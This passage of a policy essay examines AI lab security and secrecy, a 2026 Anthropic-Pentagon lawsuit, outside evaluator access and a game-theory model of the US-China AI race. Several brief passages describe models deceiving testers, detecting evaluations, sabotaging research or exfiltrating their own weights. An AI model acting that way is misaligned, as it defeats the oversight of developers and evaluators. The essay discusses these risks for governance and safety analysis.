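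On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, concluding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, dated 2 March, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Unrebutted evidence showed that it could not, because a deployed model is a fixed file that Anthropic cannot reach. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to use an early version of Mythos. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

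On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The majority accepted that the older law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but read the newer law as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail the military. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the case turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

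The evidence for that fear was weak. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, but according to Lin, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix them. The majority also cited Anthropic's objection to a possible operation, but Lin also says Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

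The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

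### What the language of competition bought

Anthropic had done more than most companies to present AI as a national contest. In January 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote an article with Matt Pottinger, a security official from Trump's first term, on how Trump could keep America's advantage in AI. A year later the government labeled Anthropic a supply risk. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the label is typically reserved for companies from countries the United States sees as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

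The language may have made things worse. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as either essential to national security or a danger to it, and both threats assume that its product is a strategic asset. A company that sells ordinary office software can usually reject a customer's terms and lose only the sale. Both threats also relied on powers that Congress had created for other purposes, as the June directive against Fable 5 later did. This is some evidence for the critics' fear that emergency tools spread beyond their original targets.

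Outside groups on both sides of the appeal used the same language. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's own warnings about threats from frontier models as a reason to side with the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

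The Pentagon wanted the same clause from every supplier, including those that had said little about Chinese spies. Hegseth's complaint was that a contractor was trying to limit him, not that its technology might be stolen, and he would probably have made it even if nobody had ever argued for guarding model weights. In 2018 Google, under pressure from its staff, decided not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Officials complained but did not blacklist the company. Their response might have been milder because the security frame was weaker then, because the defence secretary was different, or because the armed forces did not yet depend on a product like Claude. One case cannot separate these causes, but the military's growing dependence seems at least as good an explanation as the frame.

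### The case for military involvement

Khlaaf and Myers West credit military and nuclear engineers with practices that AI companies lack, such as setting thresholds in advance, testing a system for its actual use and continuing to test it in the field. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". The Pentagon and cloud providers also ran their own evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. A start-up that releases a model every few months could learn from these practices.

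The military's safety and security record is worse than its rules suggest. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the planes as missiles. The NSA, which should be among the hardest places to steal from, lost a set of hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware. Military use would also give foreign agencies more reason to make stealing a model a top priority, because the model would help to run a war.

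The America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Under Starr's principle that technologists should measure risks and leave the decision to democratic institutions, Amodei also has no better claim than any other executive to decide what the army may do. He could still refuse to sell, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

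Accountability also requires that outsiders can see how officials make decisions. In September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a federal judge in November described the panel's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public". Its technologists are also advising on military AI, but with less public debate than Anthropic's two limits received. Congress could write those limits into law or reject them. Either would satisfy Starr's principle better than leaving the decision to a secretary or a chief executive.

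## Secrecy and outside scrutiny

An AI company owes outsiders much less information than the Pentagon owes Congress, which can demand the papers even of a panel that meets in private. Apart from what a few recent laws require, the company decides what outsiders learn about a model before release, and good security requires it to withhold some of that information. Critics of the security frame fear that rules meant to protect the weights will also cover test results, accidents and plans, so that the public has to rely on a lab's own account of how dangerous its models are.

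### What a leak would cost

How much harm a leak does, and how much harm hiding does, depends on the kind of information.

| Asset | Who gains if it leaks | Who loses if it stays hidden | Does it need secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States and criminals, who can run the model without safeguards | Researchers who study how models work inside | Yes, though outsiders can examine them on the lab's own machines |
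| Training methods | Competitors at home and abroad | Researchers trying to trace a fault to its cause | Often, as much for commercial reasons as for security |
| Safety findings | Attackers, if the finding doubles as instructions | Other developers, who may repeat the mistake | Only the instructions, usually until there is a fix |
| Test results | Rivals, who learn what is possible | Customers, lawmakers and the public | Scores rarely, working attacks yes |
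| Incident reports | Attackers, while the hole is open | Other labs with the same weakness, and victims | Until the hole is closed |
| Plans for internal use | Competitors | Staff, regulators and the public, who bear risk before any release | Little beyond product details and timing |

By this comparison, a lab can guard its weights without hiding much information that bears on safety. For example, it can report that a model deceived its testers in 3 percent of trials without giving a spy the model itself.

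Security specialists have reached a compatible result. In a report for the think tank RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access would help an attacker. Read access to a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and access to its training data carries a high risk that a rival could reconstruct its abilities. Test results and ordinary queries rank lowest overall, though test results still carry a medium risk of reconstruction, and the experts worried that sensitive findings could leak by accident. The ratings are indicative judgments, and Google, which has a stake in how much access labs must grant, supported the project.

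In practice, safety findings and technical secrets are often mixed together. A report on why a model learned to deceive its testers may describe the training step that caused it. The same people and servers handle both kinds of information, and it is easier to restrict access to a whole project than to sort its papers line by line. Officials also have an incentive to withhold documents, because releasing the wrong one can end a career and withholding one rarely does.

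A lab can keep some information secret and still allow outside scrutiny if it is willing to make the effort. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that its security was insufficient against advanced state hackers. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and the largest developers must send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The public will see only anonymized totals of the incidents.

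### What labs have held back since 2025

The argument for secrecy is older than the current concern about espionage. Willison (2024) quotes an early message in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected the company to share less of its science as AI came closer. He argued that if AI suddenly began improving very fast, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He favoured openness in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, citing the risk of disinformation, and RUSI treats the restricted releases of 2026 as consolidating that practice.

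The reasons given for secrecy at AI companies have varied since 2025. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to keep its competitive edge. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might look hostile, though a person close to the company said it did not suppress security research. In July the newspaper reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss new models and had isolated some systems, out of concern about foreign spying. The same month OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, citing safety testing, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

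The restrictions of 2026 mostly concern misuse. In April Anthropic judged the first Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the government, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement temporary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

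Of these restrictions, espionage is the stated reason only for the controls on OpenAI's own staff and systems. Competition and misuse are the reasons given for most of what outsiders lost. This is some evidence that the security frame is not to blame for the labs' secrecy, but companies choose which reasons to give, and they have an incentive to cite safety rather than market share.

### The case against training AGI in secret

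A lab can also keep quiet about a model that its own staff are already using. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, warned about this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Tests before release come too late if a model sabotages research or copies its own weights out of the company during training or internal use. METR objects that secret development exposes people to these risks without their knowledge or consent. It also wants labs to take strong security measures during development, as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens, so it evidently sees no conflict between guarding a model and disclosing that it exists.

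AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the argument most fully. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025. He guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a lab achieving a new ability and announcing it. He expects the delay to grow with AGI, because the project's leaders will fear a backlash, faster rivals and officials who might shut them down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts, since each one might leak. Almost nobody could correct them if they wrongly concluded that the system was safe, and they would hold unprecedented power if they were right.

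Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify an AI race. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to learn the labs' secrets through spying, so secrecy would mainly keep information from the American public. He still wants to keep model weights away from terrorists. He proposes that labs publish their best internal test scores, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, publish their argument that those models are safe, and let employees criticize that argument without prior approval.

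Readers who debated *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on LessWrong saw drawbacks to openness. One thought that scores and employees' remarks would show other American companies which research directions work and help them raise money, and that distillation would let them close the remaining gap. The same reader pointed out that labs do not give academics models without refusal training, which suggests the labs fear misuse even by researchers. Another replied that filters and monitoring could handle 10,000 people. Someone also suggested, without considering it a strong objection, that careful labs may also be the best at keeping secrets, so forced openness could pass their knowledge to reckless competitors.

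The main disagreement is over how much a disclosure helps a rival, and there is little evidence on this. Hints in what OpenAI published may have helped DeepSeek build R1, but that is only one possible explanation. Kokotajlo could respond that a safety argument contains fewer such hints than a product launch does.

Some safety findings are dangerous in themselves. A working jailbreak, or a list of the weapons questions that a model answers too well, is much more useful to an attacker than a statement that testers found one. Software researchers usually tell the vendor first and publish after the repair, and Hurel and her colleagues recommend similar rules for AI. This does not work when a weakness cannot be repaired, for example because it affects a model whose weights are already public. A company can also abuse such rules by describing any embarrassing result as hazardous. In the June dispute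 over Fable 5, outsiders could check only Anthropic's side.

### Staff who might speak up

When a lab lets fewer people see a model, fewer people can notice that something is wrong with it. Suppose that each person who knows of a serious danger has a 2 percent chance of reporting it outside the company. If 1,000 people know, at least one will almost certainly report it. If 30 know, the chance is about 45 percent, and it falls to 26 percent if monitoring makes each of them half as likely to report it. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues influence one another, so they show only the direction of the effect.

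Government security rules require such monitoring. Since 2011 American agencies have had to run insider-threat programmes that watch users of classified networks, and since 2016 cleared contractors have had to run their own. These programmes look for unusual copying and disgruntled employees, so they can easily flag a person who is gathering evidence of wrongdoing. Someone who loses a clearance usually loses the job too. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board reviewing federal dismissals could not review the merits of a decision to revoke a clearance.

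OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He says the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers. He also says that a memo he had sent the board about weak security had already caused trouble with managers. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal, but on either account a confidentiality rule covered a document about safety.

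Two months later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, publicly asked for a right to warn. They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers involve no illegal act. They accepted that employees should still protect trade secrets. California's law now shields staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager, but it does not protect them if they go to the press.

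State involvement could weaken or strengthen this protection. Kokotajlo expects a lab that wants to avoid a shutdown to tell the president its secret early and ask for help against China, so that if an employee later reports a danger, the president's first thought will be "Traitor!" But intelligence staff have a lawful channel that private employees lack. They can take a classified complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to Congress. In 2019 a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine reached Congress this way, though officials held it back for weeks.

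### What outside evaluators can see

Organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, depend on what the labs let them see. Hurel and her colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each word, and sometimes the ability to retrain the model slightly. White-box access includes the weights, training data and design documents. More access supports better conclusions, because evaluators often cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model that behaves well in a test is harmless or has detected the test.

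Hurel and colleagues found that evaluators lack the information they need because developers restrict access out of security concerns. There is no common standard for how much access is enough, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. The labs' caution has some basis, since Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company had shared it with approved researchers. Letting evaluators alter a model's internals carries the highest risk, because a hostile evaluator could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. But letting them only question a model mostly risks jailbreaks, and every paying customer of a lab can already question its models.

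The remedies they list would give evaluators access while keeping the weights inside the lab. An evaluator can work in a protected environment from which nobody can export files, with logged sessions and passwords that expire automatically. One proposal would also tie access to an evaluator's clearance. That might reassure a lab, but if governments issue the clearances, they also decide who may check claims that governments rely on.

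Outside safety researchers had uneven access to AI models in mid-2026. In *Model access for third-parties* (2026), Cleo Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, a gap that will matter more as AI speeds up research. Participants in the post's discussion reported that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 without the usual safeguards so that METR could evaluate it before release. Apollo could not use Fable 5 without the filters that block some AI research, and a participant from another safety group said that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for its work. Another contributor thought that researchers might now need government approval to see unreleased models.

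Secrecy can extend to what access outside evaluators have. A METR employee in the discussion could not remember exactly what he was allowed to say about METR's access, though METR normally describes it in its published evaluations. One participant suggested that an evaluator with special access has reason to keep quiet about it, because hackers and spies would target the evaluator. Others found this a poor reason, since an evaluator that cannot complain in public has little leverage over a lab.

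Better security may also make it easier to grant outsiders access, as a participant in the same discussion argued. As labs come to rely less on trusting their own employees, they will need tools that remain safe even if an employee is a spy, and such tools would also be safer to give to outside researchers. This argument gives evaluators a reason to welcome some of the lab security that critics distrust.

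Outside scrutiny is also difficult because official criteria are secret or unclear. The NSA applies a classified threshold under the June executive order, so when a model passes, the public cannot tell how demanding the standard was. By mid-October the administration had still not published its wider framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. RUSI adds that "trusted partner", the order's term for early recipients of a model, is a political label that does not define what the partner may examine.

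### Pressure on open-weight release

Open-weight models conflict with the security frame most directly, because a lab cannot guard weights it has published. A government that treats the theft of weights as a national danger will find it awkward to let a company give comparable weights away. Concern about misuse is also an argument against open release, since developers lose control of their safeguards once weights are published, just as they do when weights are stolen. CFG proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have shown them to be safe.

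Restricting open-weight models would deprive outside researchers of the only models whose internals they can study without permission, and no lab's access programme fully replaces that. The benefit of restrictions depends on whether other developers follow them. In 2025 Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that it could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published a model that, according to CFG, scored higher on general benchmarks.

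So far American limits on closed models seem to have made open ones more attractive. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June 2026. The restrictions can explain only a small part of the fall, because the June directive came near the end of that period and open models were already winning users on price. The article also notes that Meta, once the leading American backer of open models, had pulled back from them, and quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who expects that China will not want models as capable as Mythos to be open either.

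Controls on open models are still mostly hypothetical. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work only at particular chokepoints. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### Atomic secrecy

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made all information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel secret by default, no matter who discovered it, until the government released it. The Act called this information "restricted data." In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes this system of secrecy as foreign to American science and democracy and contested from the start.

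The law came too late to stop the main rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, had already passed the project's essentials to the Soviets, who tested a bomb in August 1949. Kokotajlo remarks that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Secrecy kept the American public out of important decisions. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950 after very little public debate, and the advisers' report stayed classified for more than twenty years.

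Secrecy also delayed a health warning after an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954. The test contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the Atomic Energy Commission did not publish a full account of how far fallout could spread until February 1955. Fallout data could reveal secrets about the bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out its three-stage design from Japanese measurements. But the commission could have published the size of the danger zone and withheld the chemistry. The case supports both sides of the argument about AI, because safety data can reveal a design, and officials can use that possibility to hide far more.

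Some of this secrecy is easier to avoid with AI than it was with the bomb. The government owned the bomb plants and controlled everyone who knew how they worked, whereas AI labs are private and have millions of customers who find faults on their own. The case for guarding a model's weights is stronger than the case for guarding a bomb design, because a country that stole a design still needed years to make the plutonium, while a thief with the weights needs only suitable computers. Training methods are closer to bomb designs, since a rival needs chips and electricity to use them.

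### The fight over encryption

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online and learned that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the ruling pushed President Clinton to move most commercial encryption to a milder export list in November 1996. In 1999 an appeals panel found the limits on publishing unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules again, and the case ended without a final verdict.

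The same fight shows how secret evaluation can miss flaws. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which contained the backdoor that Farlow cites, and kept the chip's cipher classified. A few invited experts examined the cipher in private and vouched for it. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who had a prototype device, showed that users could disable the backdoor and keep the strong encryption. The flaw was in a part of the system that the experts had not reviewed, so it did not contradict their judgment of the cipher. A classified test of how well AI models can hack could miss other dangers in the same way.

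Encryption was easier to open up than AI is. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security rests on a short secret key, but a lab that publishes exactly how its filters work helps people evade them. Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, while a model that is good at hacking can harm others. SAN notes that the government moved in opposite directions, starting strict on encryption and loose on AI. Legal protection may also differ. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. A company that challenged such a system could cite Bernstein's victories, but none of them was a final appellate ruling.

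## Racing between the United States and China

Secrecy is supposed to keep American labs ahead of Chinese ones. Many people in the safety community value that lead because a lab that is well ahead has time to be careful. Critics of framing AI safety as lab security answer that campaigning on fear of China makes both countries hurry. Both sides can be right, and a simple game theory model shows how the two effects trade off.

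### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a contest between teams that gain speed by skimping on precautions. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

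A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has picked a level of safety, the follower can let it win. The follower then has a chance s of an outcome it values at 1 − e, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is then also its chance of success. Overtaking pays only if

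s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore be as safe as s = D/e without tempting the follower to cut its precautions, or completely safe if D is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. If the leader tried to be safer than that, the follower would take fewer precautions to get ahead, the leader would respond by cutting its own, and both would continue until the leader was back at D/e.

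Only the follower's enmity appears in this calculation. The paper gives every team the same e, so it doesn't need to distinguish the follower's enmity from the leader's, but the distinction matters here. While an American lab is ahead, its caution depends on how much China fears an American victory. American hostility to China affects that caution only if it changes that fear.

### Theft, security and hostility

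Suppose that theft has halved an American lab's lead over a Chinese one, from 0.2 to 0.1, and that e is 0.5. The American lab can maintain a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If better security restores the lead to 0.2, the lab can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. But if the campaign for better security also alarms the Chinese so much that e doubles to 1, the lab can maintain only 0.2/1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster returns to 80 percent.

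Security makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the hostility. If the campaign had raised hostility, e, by half, to 0.75, the lab could still have maintained a safety level of about 0.27, higher than where it started.

The starting level of enmity also matters because e cannot exceed 1 in this model, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. If e was 0.9 before the campaign, the campaign could raise it by at most a ninth, so doubling the lead would still raise safety from 0.11 to 0.2. There is therefore little reason to fear the campaign if Beijing already regards an American win as a catastrophe, but much more if Beijing is fairly relaxed about one. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured D or e for any real lab.

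### What rivals know about each other

Spies collect information as well as files, and the paper's oddest result concerns information. For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

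A race is safest when teams don't know their own strength or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

This apparent argument for secrecy depends on the first row, which is probably out of reach. In 2013 the paper could assume that researchers didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Labs now test their models constantly and know much more about their capability. In the other two rows, secrecy about progress makes no difference to the risk of disaster at full enmity and raises it at half. Secrecy does better when capability matters more than risk-taking. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 2 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both know everything.

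Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Similarly, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance and found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Presumably a firm that holds back wants to see that its rival is holding back too. On this account, a lab should guard its weights to preserve its lead but has a much weaker case for hiding its test scores.

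### What the model leaves out

The model represents a single sprint between teams with fixed capabilities. The contest over AI differs in ways that affect the case for lab security.

American labs also race each other. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ from pair to pair, in which case the leader can be only as safe as its most constraining rival allows. Suppose a domestic competitor is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese lab is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.4. The domestic competitor limits the leader to a safety of 0.2, while the Chinese lab would allow 0.25. Doubling the lead over the Chinese lab raises its limit to 0.5, but the leader's safety stays at 0.2 because of the domestic competitor. Brundage's judgment that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor suggests that this is the realistic case.

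Security also slows the leader. If the measures that restore a lead of 0.2 also reduce the leader's capability by 0.05, the lead is only 0.15. At e = 0.5, the lab can then sustain a safety of 0.3, compared with 0.4 if security did not reduce capability.

In this model, a lab chooses its level of safety based on the lead it thinks it has, which may differ from its actual lead. People who warn about theft are telling the leading lab that it is less far ahead than it looks. A lab that is ahead by 0.2 but believes it is ahead by 0.1 will choose the same low level of safety as a lab whose lead has actually been cut to 0.1 by theft. A false warning about theft is therefore as dangerous in the model as a true one. The imaginary missile gap affected American politicians in the same way.

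The model's central assumption, that competitive position drives people to cut corners, has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave people a choice between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, where the unsafe choice was faster but increased their own risk. The experiment tested whether people responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their place in the race, and found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. But individuals playing a game are very different from a government or a company's board.

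### How companies sold Washington a race

Most of the evidence on whether the security frame raises hostility concerns a broader story, that America is in a race with China and must win it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separated the risks of telling that story from the risks of an actual race, and proposed describing AI in ways that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, he calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

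The article describes a decade of lobbying in which technology executives invoked competition with China. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a privacy scandal, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's submission to the administration that year mentioned China more than 30 times in support of requests such as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

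The safety community was also involved in this history. People who had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office did the key work on the chip controls of October 2022. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the race model. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk, gave money to the Washington centre.

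This is the best evidence that the community helped turn AI into a contest before the recent alarm about stolen weights. It shows who held the posts, but not that other officials would have decided differently. The article's author wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so he has a view to defend. But the passages about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) run against Transformer's interest, since Open Philanthropy is also its main funder.

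Most of the lobbying invoked the race with China rather than Chinese espionage. A company that says America must beat China usually wants money or freedom from regulation, while someone who warns that Chinese agents will steal model weights wants to impose a burden on the company. Both assume that a Chinese win would be terrible, and an official who accepts that premise could decide either to help AI companies or to restrict them. Biden's officials concluded that they should deny China chips. In 2025, Trump's officials kept the race framing but concluded that they should remove rules and spread American technology around the world. David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American hardware and software. Safety advocates who help establish the premise can't control which policies officials base on it.

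### The China argument against regulation

California's SB 1047 shows how opponents of AI safety legislation can use fear of China against it. The 2024 bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and protect them against theft. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", even though the bill's security requirements would have made it harder for China to steal from American labs.

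The argument has had mixed success. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he objected mainly to which models it covered. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI cited the race, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and California adopted a narrower safety law that autumn. The argument had more success in the White House, where Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order.

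In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the argument for deregulating AI to gain a lead the "Regulation Sacrifice." It holds only if the lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer. Abiri, a law professor, thinks all three assumptions are false. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

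A gap in benchmark scores can understate the difference between two models, and, as Abiri acknowledges in his notes, the research on whether rules hurt innovation comes largely from environmental regulation. But if leads do vanish in months, D is always small, and neither haste nor secrecy can add much safety. A hawk could reply that leads vanish partly because of leaks and distillation, so Abiri's figures also support guarding the labs.

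Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a deeper objection in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. A race needs a finish line, and they think AI has none, because rivals copy each advance. OpenAI said little about how its reasoning model o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024. But the release alone showed competitors that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. A leader that moves faster may therefore speed up its rivals without widening its lead.

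They concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have sustained leads for decades, but attribute this to factories and hands-on know-how that are hard to copy. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a lasting one, but doubt it would, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would limit progress. Aschenbrenner disagrees. If self-improvement works as he expects, the race has something like a finish line, and the 2013 model describes the danger fairly well.

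Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race creates a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in 1978 that this dilemma is mild when defence is easy to tell from attack. By that standard, lab security should be among the least provocative measures available. It takes away nothing that China had a right to, whereas a ban on chip sales stops Chinese companies from buying chips they had been buying.

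### Beijing's response to the accusations

In the race model, the follower's enmity is the one that matters, so American talk would have its effect by changing China's attitude. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI never mentions AGI, and its latest five-year plan calls only for exploring paths to it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power for building AGI. If Beijing thinks of AI as something like electricity, its enmity (e in the model) is well below 1, and American talk could raise it considerably.

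Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 and reported that a Chinese participant said the new American plan made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. The plan's opening line declares a race for "global dominance". This is a second-hand report of one person's view, and the complaint was about the declared aim of dominance, not about guarding weights.

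How much Beijing has to fear from an American win depends largely on what Americans say they would do with it. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a strategy in which democracies would build a superior AI-enabled military and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became democracies. A Chinese official who took that literally would set e close to 1.

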